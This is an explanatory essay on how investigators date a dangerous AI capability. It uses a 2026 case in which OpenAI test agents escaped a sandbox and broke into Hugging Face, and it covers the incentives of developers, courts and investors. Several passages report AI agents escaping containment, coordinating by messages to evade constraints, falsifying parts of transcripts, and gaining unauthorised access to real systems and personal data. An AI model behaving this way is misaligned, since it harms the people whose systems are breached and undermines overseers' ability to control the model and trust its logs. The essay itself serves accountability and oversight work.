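# Dating a dangerous AI capability after an incident: developers' incentives and independent evidence

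## What is being dated, and why the developer's date needs checking

When an AI system causes harm or breaks into a computer without permission, investigators usually want to know when the system first became able to do this and when the company that developed it knew. The developer normally supplies both dates because it holds the system and most of the records. The developer can answer honestly and still mislead investigators, because "when" may refer to several different events.

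A 2026 case illustrates the difficulty. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that models under internal testing had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report whose table of key events begins on April 20, when agents (models running with tools that let them act) wrote a stray file to an internal server. On May 12, an agent left a message there for other agents. On May 26, agents reached outside machines from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep closed.

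April 20, May 12, May 26 or July 11 is defensible as the date the capability first appeared, depending on which capability is meant. The April file harmed nobody and is no evidence of skill at breaking in. The May 26 connection is evidence that agents could get out, and the events of July 11 are evidence that they could get into another company's systems. The same model may not be behind all four events. OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models, one of which later drove the break-in, over May and June, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The April file may well have come from some other model.

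### How a model is made, and what records it leaves

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes them in small steps over weeks or months. The developer first trains the model to predict text. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. During training, the developer also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A checkpoint is about the best evidence for dating a capability, because someone can load it a year later and test it for an ability that nobody had in mind when the developer saved it.

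On its own, a model only produces output such as text. To make it act, the developer runs it in a harness, software that gives the model tools, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results so it can take the next step. Each run leaves a transcript, a record of the instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Developers run these agents during training, then in evaluations (tests of what a model can do), then in everyday use by staff or customers. Much of the training and testing takes place in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

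An evaluation's results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training (fine-tuning) that testers use to draw out what a model can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. A model may therefore score low because it lacks a capability or because the testers failed to draw it out.

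There are also more ordinary records, including server and network logs, security alerts, incident tickets and staff messages. The machine-generated records are evidence of what a model could do and did, but an investigator needs the records people wrote to establish what anybody knew.

Nobody reads most transcripts. After the break-in, OpenAI used automated methods to go back over millions of runs. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and of the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the incident from outside and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they gave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable" AI agents. A transcript can therefore contain proof of something for months without anyone knowing. Transcripts are also imperfect evidence. METR found that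 agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Where server logs survive, it makes sense to compare the transcripts with them.

### Five dates

In this hypothetical case, the capability is escaping a sandbox unaided. On February 3 the developer saves a checkpoint that has the capability, but nobody tests for it. On March 10 an agent escapes during a training run, and the developer stores the transcript unread. On April 2 a similar run triggers a security alert, and the engineer on duty closes it as a network fault without opening the transcript. On June 15 a researcher looking into something else reads the March transcript, understands it and tells a manager. On July 1 an agent escapes again and damages another firm's systems. On July 20 the developer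 publishes a notice. Five people now each give a date for when the capability "appeared".

| Who answers | Answer | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| A tester who reruns old checkpoints | February 3 | Date of presence: when a model first had the capability, seen or unseen |
| An analyst who searches old transcripts | March 10 | Date of first record: when the capability first shows in a log, transcript or test result |
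| The injured firm's lawyer | April 2 | Date of constructive knowledge: when reasonable care would have revealed the capability, so that the law treats the developer as knowing |
| The researcher | June 15 | Date of knowledge: when someone at the developer understood what the record showed |
| A newspaper reader | July 20 | Date of public disclosure: when outsiders could first learn of it |

All five are honest and have the facts right. But the developer had 90 days in which it could have prevented the damage according to the lawyer's answer, 16 according to the researcher's, and none according to the newspaper reader's.

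Some of these dates constrain others. A model must have a capability before it can use it, so the date of presence is never later than the date of first record. Further searching can move the first record earlier but will rarely move it later. OpenAI allows for this in its April entry by calling the file the "earliest confirmed" activity of its kind in 2026 on that server and the first "known" instance. Constructive knowledge usually falls between first record and knowledge, but it could precede any record if a careful developer would have run a test that produced one. Disclosure tends to come last, though an outsider can disclose an incident first. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken in, and OpenAI connected its own models with the intrusion only on July 20.

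The date of knowledge may be the most open to dispute of the five, though it looks the simplest, because people within a company can know different things. By OpenAI's account, an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and gaining disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Whether OpenAI knew in May depends on what that team wrote down and to whom, since the team could have seen the behavior without understanding it.

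A claim of constructive knowledge avoids this problem because it requires no proof that any particular person understood. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, leans toward such a claim. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before it. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The qualification matters because constructive knowledge depends on what reasonable care would have revealed at the time. In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI also objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

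### How much success counts as a capability

A capability has to be defined before it can be dated, and a narrower definition gives a later date. Academic researchers published ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke out, on May 11, 2026. It measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reproduces the published scores, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks and its GPT-5.4 solved 54. If the capability is defined as building working attacks from known flaws, these scores show that earlier models publicly had it two months before the break-in. The scores do not settle whether those models could also break into a defended company by finding new flaws.

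Then comes the threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on carrying abilities over from one model to another, offers a formal definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* treats a capability as present when

E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the model's score on question q under prompt p, E is the average over many questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline that the average must clearly exceed. The result must also survive small changes of wording. A capability that prompting or steering can bring out is "latent", and one that needs further training is "absent". After an incident, an investigator needs to know what the model could do when somebody set it up properly and it tried. By that standard, a latent capability is already present. The average includes poor prompts as well as good ones, so it can date the capability too late.

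*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the probability that a model solves a given task. Below a tiny bound ε, the task is practically impossible for the model. Above a second bound δ, the model solves it reliably. In between, successes may be lucky guesses. The date therefore depends on the choice of δ. Suppose a tester reruns the invented developer's checkpoints, and the January 20 checkpoint gets out of the sandbox in 1 attempt out of 100, while the February 3 checkpoint does so in 30. Setting δ at 1% dates the capability to January 20 or before, 25% dates it to between the two checkpoints, and 50% dates it to after both.

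There is a good case for using the low bar to date a dangerous capability, because developers run agents in large numbers. At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and according to METR, OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. The developer can fairly reply that a one-in-a-hundred success is easy to miss, which bears on when it should have known about the capability but doesn't change the date the capability was present.

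Failures need the same care. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a missing capability from one failed item, since the cause may be unstable output, ambiguous wording or grading software that misread the answer. If a developer says it tested for a capability in February and the model failed, the strength of that evidence depends on the number and quality of the attempts.

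### Capability, propensity and the help a model gets

A capability is what a model can do when it is properly set up and tries, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Propensity is how readily it does something it can do. Either can change without the other. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, propensity could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the sparse ones used in research. This is good news about the products, but it isn't evidence that the model had become less capable.

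Propensity affects dating because a model leaves no record of what it never attempts. The February checkpoint in the invented case might get out in 30 of 100 attempts when a tester instructs it to, but try only once in 10,000 runs on ordinary tasks. How long the capability went unrecorded would then depend largely on chance. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), includes a real example. OpenAI had disclosed that earlier models met the same obstacle in the sandbox and gave up. They may have been unable to get past it or merely less persistent. To find out which, someone would have to run the earlier models again with instructions to continue and a generous budget. A developer who states that no model did this before July may be right about behaviour, but listeners may wrongly take it as a statement about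 ability.

A capability can also depend more on how a model is run than on the model itself. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. A single copy of the same model might have failed. Anyone dating a capability should therefore state which model had it, in which harness, with how many copies and how much compute. Otherwise, a claim that "the model" gained a capability in July could mean only that many copies first pooled their work then.

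Suppose the February checkpoint fails every time in the harness its developer had in February, but succeeds in one written in November. Under the definition used here, the capability was present in February, because the weights have not changed. It would be unfair, though, to treat the developer as having known in February what only a November tool could reveal. The new harness changes the date of presence but not the date of constructive knowledge, unless a careful developer could have built a similar harness in February.

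### Why outsiders depend on the developer

Outsiders hold some evidence. IST notes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions. Academic benchmarks also show what released models could do by a certain date. But a victim's logs begin with the attack. Evidence that a capability existed earlier is in checkpoints, training transcripts and staff messages, and the developer holds nearly all of these. OpenAI moved the affected family of checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This is a sensible security measure, but it means no outsider can test those checkpoints without the company's cooperation or a court order.

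The METR investigation shows how much invited outsiders can check. Its three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period in scope, June 26 to July 13, supplied transcripts in stages and could redact non-public information. METR praised OpenAI's openness, credited the company with extending the visits and sharing more data on request, and reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. But the earlier incidents from training were out of scope, so the investigation neither confirms nor corrects the April and May dates. Public authorities have also had to ask OpenAI for records. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve everything about the breach. California alleges that its subpoenas produced "just a smattering of publicly available information"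 and some redacted material, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

None of this implies that developers' dates are false. The April 20 entry comes from OpenAI's own report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs after the Hugging Face disclosure and reported three break-ins of its own, the earliest dating to April. This look-back search, meaning a search of old transcripts for behaviour that nobody was looking for when they were made, produced a result that was unwelcome to Anthropic. A developer's date still needs checking because it depends on how hard the developer searched and which of the five dates it chose to give, and because money may depend on the answer.

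For someone who has to establish a date, or judge one, the work falls into this order:

1. Find out who gains from an early date and who from a late one.
2. Compare how firms in other industries have dated what they knew.
3. Line up the developer's successive accounts and note which dates moved, and in which direction.
4. Secure the records before anyone deletes them, and deal with claims that some are confidential.
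5. Collect the records and reports that the law already obliges the developer to make.
6. If the developer says that the capability appeared suddenly, test that claim.
7. Estimate the dates of presence and first record from old models and old transcripts.
8. Where the material for that is missing, work out what an archive would have had to hold.

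## Who gains from an early date and who from a late one

A developer facing a lawsuit usually gains from a late date of knowledge, because many legal claims depend on what it knew, or should have known, before the harm. The date of presence matters less in court, and a developer selling a model may even want to claim an early one. An investigator therefore has to ask separately who gains from each of the five dates.

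### Claims that depend on what the developer knew

Negligence is the ordinary claim against someone who caused harm through carelessness. Under American law, the injured party must show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant did not take reasonable care to prevent it. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. On that formula, a defendant who skipped a precaution was careless if

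B < p × H

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance of harm without it, and H is the size of the harm. An earlier record raises the p that a careful developer would have used. Take the invented developer whose February checkpoint could escape its sandbox, and suppose that a stronger sandbox costs $1 million and an escape does $50 million of damage. With no escape on file, the developer could reasonably put the chance at 1%. The expected damage is then $500,000, and the stronger sandbox isn't worth its price. With an escape on file, 10% is more realistic, and the expected damage is $5 million. Doing without the stronger sandbox became careless on April 2 if the engineer on duty should have opened the transcript, and on June 15 if not.

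The parties can also dispute what had to be foreseeable. American courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events, so the harm can be described broadly or narrowly. If the harm is agents getting internet access they were not meant to have, OpenAI's records contain a precedent from late May. If it is agents breaking into another company, OpenAI can argue more plausibly that the July incident was new. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes the broad view, describing several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. So do the 15 state attorneys general in their August letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI it was "on notice of the risks", citing notes in which an agent explained how others could get free of the company's constraints. They relied on press reports for this,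 so the letter is better evidence of what the states may argue than of what OpenAI knew.

The same fact can help a developer answer one claim and hurt it in another. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, guardrails used in the company's commercial products would have detected the incident. That helps OpenAI answer an accusation that it misdescribed the safety of those products. But in a negligence case, it suggests that a working precaution already existed and that B, the burden of taking it, was small.

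A seller can also be liable for failing to warn. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks. The duty can continue after the sale if the seller learns of a substantial risk and can identify the customers who face it. A company that serves its model over the internet can email all its customers in an afternoon, so it would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. If it said nothing until the public disclosure, a later date of knowledge makes its silence look shorter. A model still in testing has no customers to warn, and it is much less settled whether its developer must warn strangers whose systems the model might reach.

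Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant, depend most directly on the date of knowledge. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows them for, among other things, despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety, and it requires clear and convincing evidence. Constructive knowledge isn't enough, because a person can't consciously disregard the contents of a transcript they haven't read. If the defendant is a corporation, the conscious disregard must be on the part of an officer, director or managing agent. The gap between what an OpenAI team saw in late May and what the company's leaders understood in July could therefore be worth a lot of money. The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but an award on a $20 million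 loss could still be well over $100 million. Unfortunately, the California rule also gives senior managers a reason to prefer not to be told.

Consumer-protection claims concern what a company told the public. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. An investigator compares the date of each safety statement with the dates of presence and knowledge. California's false-advertising statute covers statements that the seller knew, or with reasonable care should have known, to be untrue or misleading. Suppose the invented developer wrote on its website on May 1 that its models could not leave their sandboxes. The statement was already false, because the capability had been present since February 3. Constructive knowledge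 from April 2 would be enough for liability under the California statute. An accusation of deliberate lying would fail for May, when nobody had yet understood the transcript, but would have a good basis for every day the statement stayed up after June 15. The states investigating OpenAI also face the difficulty of connecting a break-in during internal testing with something OpenAI told consumers.

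### The EU's new product liability rules

People injured by products that reach the EU market from December 9, 2026 won't have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) cites a recital under which developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A correction of May 2026 changed the start date's wording to "after 8 December 2026", though some summaries give it as "after December 9". Products already on the market before the start date stay under the 1985 directive.

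Article 11(1)(e) gives a developer a "development-risk defence": it can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case on the similar clause in the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What the developer itself knew does not matter. For an AI model, the question is roughly whether a tester using the best available elicitation methods could have found the dangerous capability. If a February paper described a harness that would have revealed it, the defence is weak from February onwards, even if nobody at the company read the paper.

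The developer's own unread transcripts are harder to classify. They may not count as accessible knowledge, because outsiders could not consult them. But if an agent escaped during an ordinary training run, it is difficult to argue that nobody could have discovered it was able to escape.

The defence also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a developer keeps control while it can still supply updates. This most likely means that a developer hosting a model has to show that the defect was undiscoverable for as long as it hosted the model, not just on launch day. That makes the defence much harder to use, because elicitation methods improve quickly.

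A developer gains nothing under Article 11 by claiming that the capability arrived with a later update within its control. Article 11(1)(c) exempts a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That exemption would otherwise favor dating the capability late, but Article 11(2) withdraws it for defects due to software or updates within the manufacturer's control.

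Article 18 also lets countries deny developers the development-risk defence. Countries can keep existing rules that do this if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026, and they can introduce new ones for specific categories of products. Where these rules apply, compensation does not depend on when the defect became discoverable, so developers have one less reason to argue for a late date.

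The drafters wanted to help claimants who cannot get the evidence, and the Council of the EU (2024) cited technical and scientific complexity, including in AI cases, as a reason for the revision. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with trade secrets protected. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and proving it is excessively difficult. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

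None of these presumptions establishes a date. But the developer must prove the development-risk defence, so it is at a disadvantage if its old transcripts and checkpoints are missing.

These rules would have done little for Hugging Face, even if they had applied in July. The directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, and it doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes or to data used professionally. A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service, which means first using it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The developer of a research model that runs only on American computers would probably be exempt. A developer that uses an unreleased model for commercial work in a European office might not be, since "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a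 product for its own use.

This gap matters more as developers keep strong models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time. Someone injured by such a model would probably have to rely on a negligence claim, so when the developer knew of the danger would matter again.

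### What a company tells investors

A company that sells shares describes the main risks to buyers, and it can mislead them by calling a risk hypothetical when the event has already happened. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let a claim proceed over a bug that had exposed private data on Google's social network. According to the complaint, executives learned of the bug in the spring of 2018, yet the company told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2023 the court also let a claim proceed that Facebook had warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding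 the question. The Sixth Circuit had taken a view more favorable to companies in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), reasoning that risk warnings are about the future and that investors should not read them as reports on the present.

How much the date of knowledge matters depends on the law. Rule 10b-5, the general American ban on securities fraud, requires intent or serious recklessness, so a late date of knowledge is a defence. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers errors in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability under Section 11 "virtually absolute", even for innocent misstatements. Directors and underwriters, however, can defend themselves by showing they investigated reasonably.

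A company preparing to list its shares has a good reason to search its old transcripts first, because its registration statement has to be accurate on the day it takes effect. If the company finds an early break-in before that day, it can add a paragraph to the filing. If an outsider finds the break-in a year later and the shares fall, the company may owe investors their losses.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing on June 1, 2026, before it had disclosed any break-ins by its models. The public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the filing states as fact that four models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic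 also said it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Other passages are conditional. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports another warning, that models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

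An investor who has read about the four models could hardly claim that Anthropic used the word "could" to hide the possibility of break-ins. The claim would be stronger if a more serious, undisclosed incident came to light. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", but he is criticizing its emphasis, not alleging that it presented a past event as hypothetical. Anthropic can still amend the document, which had not taken effect when it was filed.

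CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI has filed too, but confidentially, so outsiders can't compare the filing's wording with the company's incident reports. The Week (2026) dates the filing to June and reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. It also suggests that Alabama's investigation could damage those plans. Another document that OpenAI gave investors in 2026 listed at least 14 lawsuits by ChatGPT users or their families as already filed, according to a report on Newsfilter. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* quotes conditional warnings about the Microsoft partnership, which OpenAI called standard legal-risk disclosure. When OpenAI's registration statement becomes public, an investigator should compare its wording on escaped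 agents with the dates the company gives in the California lawsuit.

### When a late date pays

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A developer has found an old record showing that it knew of a capability months before an incident, and it has to decide which date to give. Admitting the early date costs it L in damages and fines. If it claims a late date and the record never surfaces, it pays nothing. If the record does surface, the developer pays L plus a penalty P for the misstatement. With q as the chance of that happening, the late date costs q(L + P) on average, and it is the cheaper choice when

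q(L + P) < L, or q < L / (L + P)

With L = 100 and P = 50, a developer gains from the late date whenever q is below two thirds. Because that threshold is high, a developer acting only on this calculation would often take the risk.

The chance q rises with the number of people who know about the record. If ten employees know, and each independently has a 10% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 65%, just under the threshold. With an eleventh employee it is 69%, and the developer no longer expects to gain from the late date. Legal protection for people who report problems works partly by raising q.

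A larger penalty helps, but it must grow with the harm. If P rises to 300 while L stays at 100, the threshold drops to one quarter. If L rises to 1,000 while P stays at 50, the threshold rises to 95%, so a fixed fine for misdating deters least when the harm is largest. Insurance may not absorb much of a very large L. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

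The penalty P applies only if someone can show that the late date is a misstatement. Suppose the old record shows an agent leaving its sandbox but not entering another company's systems. The developer can define the capability as breaking into another company and date it to the incident itself. The definition is defensible, so P is close to zero. If the record surfaces, the developer incurs the same L it would have incurred by giving the early date, so the late date has a lower expected loss for any q below one. This is a reason to expect developers to choose convenient definitions more often than they lie outright. An investigator can guard against this by fixing the definition before asking for the date. A definition the developer published before the incident is especially useful, because the developer chose it without knowing which date it would later need.

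The calculation leaves out several things that favour honesty. Regulators and courts often treat a company more leniently if it comes forward. If an early admission reduces the cost from 100 to 60, the threshold drops from two thirds to two fifths. A developer also expects to deal with the same regulators, customers and recruits after the next incident, and many of its staff would refuse to sign a misleading report. The illustration also assumes that the developer has found the earlier record, but many developers will give a late date simply because they haven't found anything earlier.

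### Silence and the choice not to look

A developer can also decline to give a date. Silence helps it less when outsiders know it has the information. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if everyone knows a seller has information it can prove, buyers will take silence as a sign of bad news. The seller with the best news therefore speaks, then the seller with the next best, until only the seller with the worst news has nothing to gain by speaking. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains that this process can stop early because outsiders often cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to reveal. A company with bad news can then stay silent without revealing that its news is bad.

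A simple version of Dye's model shows how much can stay hidden. Score what a developer's old records would show on a scale from 0 (it knew long before the incident) to 1 (there is no earlier trace), with every score equally likely. Let s be the chance, in outsiders' eyes, that the developer has searched its records. A developer that has searched will publish the result only if it is better than what outsiders would assume from silence. The cut-off x is the score at which publishing and silence are equally good:

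x = [(1 − s) × ½ + s × x × x/2] / [(1 − s) + s × x]

The right-hand side is the average score among silent developers. Those that have not searched average ½, and those that have searched and are hiding a score below x average x/2. The solution is

x = √(1 − s) / (1 + √(1 − s))

If outsiders think there is a 75% chance that the developer has searched, x is one third, and the developer can hide the worst third of possible results. If they think the chance is 99%, the developer can hide only the worst eleventh.

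An investigator should therefore establish early whether the developer ran a search, even before learning what it found. Silence about the results is much more incriminating when there is proof of a search. When Anthropic announced its look-back search, it gave up most of the protection that comes from outsiders not knowing whether a search took place.

Requiring companies to disclose the dangers they find can discourage them from looking. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 2012) models a company that chooses whether to pay for information about its product's dangers. Once the company has the information, consumers are better off if it must disclose. But a company that can stay silent about bad results has more reason to test, and the additional testing can do more good than mandatory disclosure. The same holds if the company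 is liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, so it gains nothing by hiding the danger from consumers, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect.

The same incentive applies to old transcripts. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its archive contains a record whose disclosure would cause it a loss of 100. If it searches and must disclose what it finds, its expected loss is 30. If it doesn't search, and somebody else has a 20% chance of finding the record if it exists, its expected loss is 6. The search is worthwhile only if it saves the developer at least 24 in some other way, perhaps by preventing another break-in.

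Polinsky and Shavell's argument faces two good objections in the case of AI. First, developers have to test their models anyway, because they cannot sell or improve a system without knowing what it can do. Second, the law can discourage ignorance by treating a developer as knowing what a reasonable search would have revealed, a rule called constructive knowledge. But commercial testing mostly measures useful abilities, and a court may be slow to find that reasonable care includes rereading millions of transcripts. The argument is therefore strongest for look-back searches, which cost money, produce little to sell and may turn up evidence against the company that pays for them.

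### Who wants an early date

Developers sometimes want an early date themselves. A capability can impress customers even if it frightens regulators, and the developer that had it first may want the credit. Being ahead is also worth a great deal of money. CBS News put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion when the company announced its filing, and Mills notes that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. A company's launch announcement may therefore give an earlier date of presence than its lawyers would.

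An early date of knowledge can also help a developer that acted on what it knew. If the invented developer had understood the March transcript in March and repaired the sandbox the next day, the early date would have been evidence of good monitoring. An early date does the most damage when the developer then did nothing for months, and it may also show that the developer missed a reporting deadline.

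The effects of early warnings are more mixed. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within a year, and perhaps within six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. Such a warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told of the risk, but easier for a hacked company to argue that the harm was foreseeable. The developer can still claim that it did not know its own model had the capability, but it can hardly claim that the danger was unimaginable.

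Outside critics of OpenAI gain from an early date of knowledge because they can then blame staff for more decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that employees made "many safety and security decisions", including what to do after discovering that models were coordinating to escape. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, may gain publicity as well as penalties from a finding that a company ignored clear warnings. These parties also know the outcome, which makes early signs look clearer than they were.

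Others have interests that are easier to overlook:

| Party | Date it would prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injured company or person | Early knowledge by the developer, but a late date for its own awareness | Time limits for suing often run from the day the victim knew or should have known, as with the three years under the EU directive |
| Liability insurer | Early knowledge | Many policies exclude problems the customer knew about before the cover began |
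| Rival developer | Early, unless its own models had the capability too | It may win customers, but it may also attract an investigation |
| Outside evaluator that tested the model and raised no concern | Late presence | An early date means its tests missed the capability |
| Employee who raised the alarm | Early knowledge | It confirms that managers heard the warning |
| Engineer who closed the alert | Late constructive knowledge | An early date suggests carelessness |
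| Researcher who predicted the capability | Early presence | It makes the prediction look better |

A date deserves more weight when the person who gives it would have benefited from a different one. By that standard, the April dates that OpenAI and Anthropic published count in their favour, though an April event that harmed nobody, like OpenAI's stray file, is less damaging to admit than knowledge that a manager ignored. It also helps to compare what a developer told different audiences, since its interests vary with the audience. If a spring launch announcement describes a model as able to find and exploit serious flaws, and a court filing dates that ability to July, either the two documents use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

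## How firms in other industries have dated what they knew

If firms benefit from saying they learned of a danger late, we would expect some firms outside AI to have done so too. Lawsuits and regulators have made enough old company records public to check this. The most complete record concerns the ignition switch of a small car.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002, General Motors (GM) began selling cars in which the ignition key turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving, which stopped the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have disabled the airbags. It admitted the facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), part of a settlement in which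 GM forfeited $900 million and prosecutors deferred criminal charges for three years.

GM's March 2001 specification required a torque (turning force) of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the ignition key out of the Run position. The supplier's early switches repeatedly failed to meet it. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. Drivers soon complained of stalling. In June 2005, two GM safety executives confirmed on a test drive that a knee could switch off a Chevrolet Cobalt. GM then admitted the problem to the press but denied that it affected safety.

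In April 2006, the same engineer authorised a new switch with a longer plunger, the spring-loaded pin that holds the key in position. The new switch met the specification. But he kept the old part number, against GM's accepted practice, so nobody could tell the two versions apart without opening them.

The missing label misled GM's own investigators. Staff had tracked Cobalt crashes with uninflated airbags since 2007, and by 2011 one of them had noticed that the problem seemed to stop after the 2007 model year. The switch could hardly explain this if every car had the same one. In spring 2012, GM engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed that one key turned with little effort, so they bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop and measured the force needed to turn the key in several cars. A more careful study that May found that the torque rose to the specified level in cars built from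 some point in 2006. When GM's investigator asked the switch engineer what had changed, the engineer denied any relevant change.

An outsider found the explanation. Brooke Melton had died in Georgia in 2010 while driving a 2005 Cobalt, and her parents sued. NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014) describes how their expert, Mark Hood of McSwain Engineering, compared a 2005 switch with a replacement from a dealer. He then collected switches from wrecked cars of the 2005 to 2008 model years, x-rayed them and took them apart. In exhibits that McSwain Engineering (2014) prepared, the old switch turns at 9.24 newton-centimetres and the new replacement at 17.57. The exhibits also give plunger heights:

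| Cobalt the switch came from | Plunger height |
|---|---|
| 2005 model | 3.68 mm |
| 2006 model | 3.71 mm |
| 2007 model, built August 2006 | 3.95 mm |
| 2007 model, built March 2007 | 4.77 mm |
| 2008 model | 5.08 mm |

The largest change falls between August 2006 and March 2007. With one switch per row, that range is only rough, but Hood needed nothing from GM to find it. It shows when the new part reached cars, but not when anyone approved it. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* puts the start of production some time after June 26, 2006. Hood told NSPE that his side never learned of the April decision during the lawsuit. GM received the supplier's documents on that decision only in October 2013.

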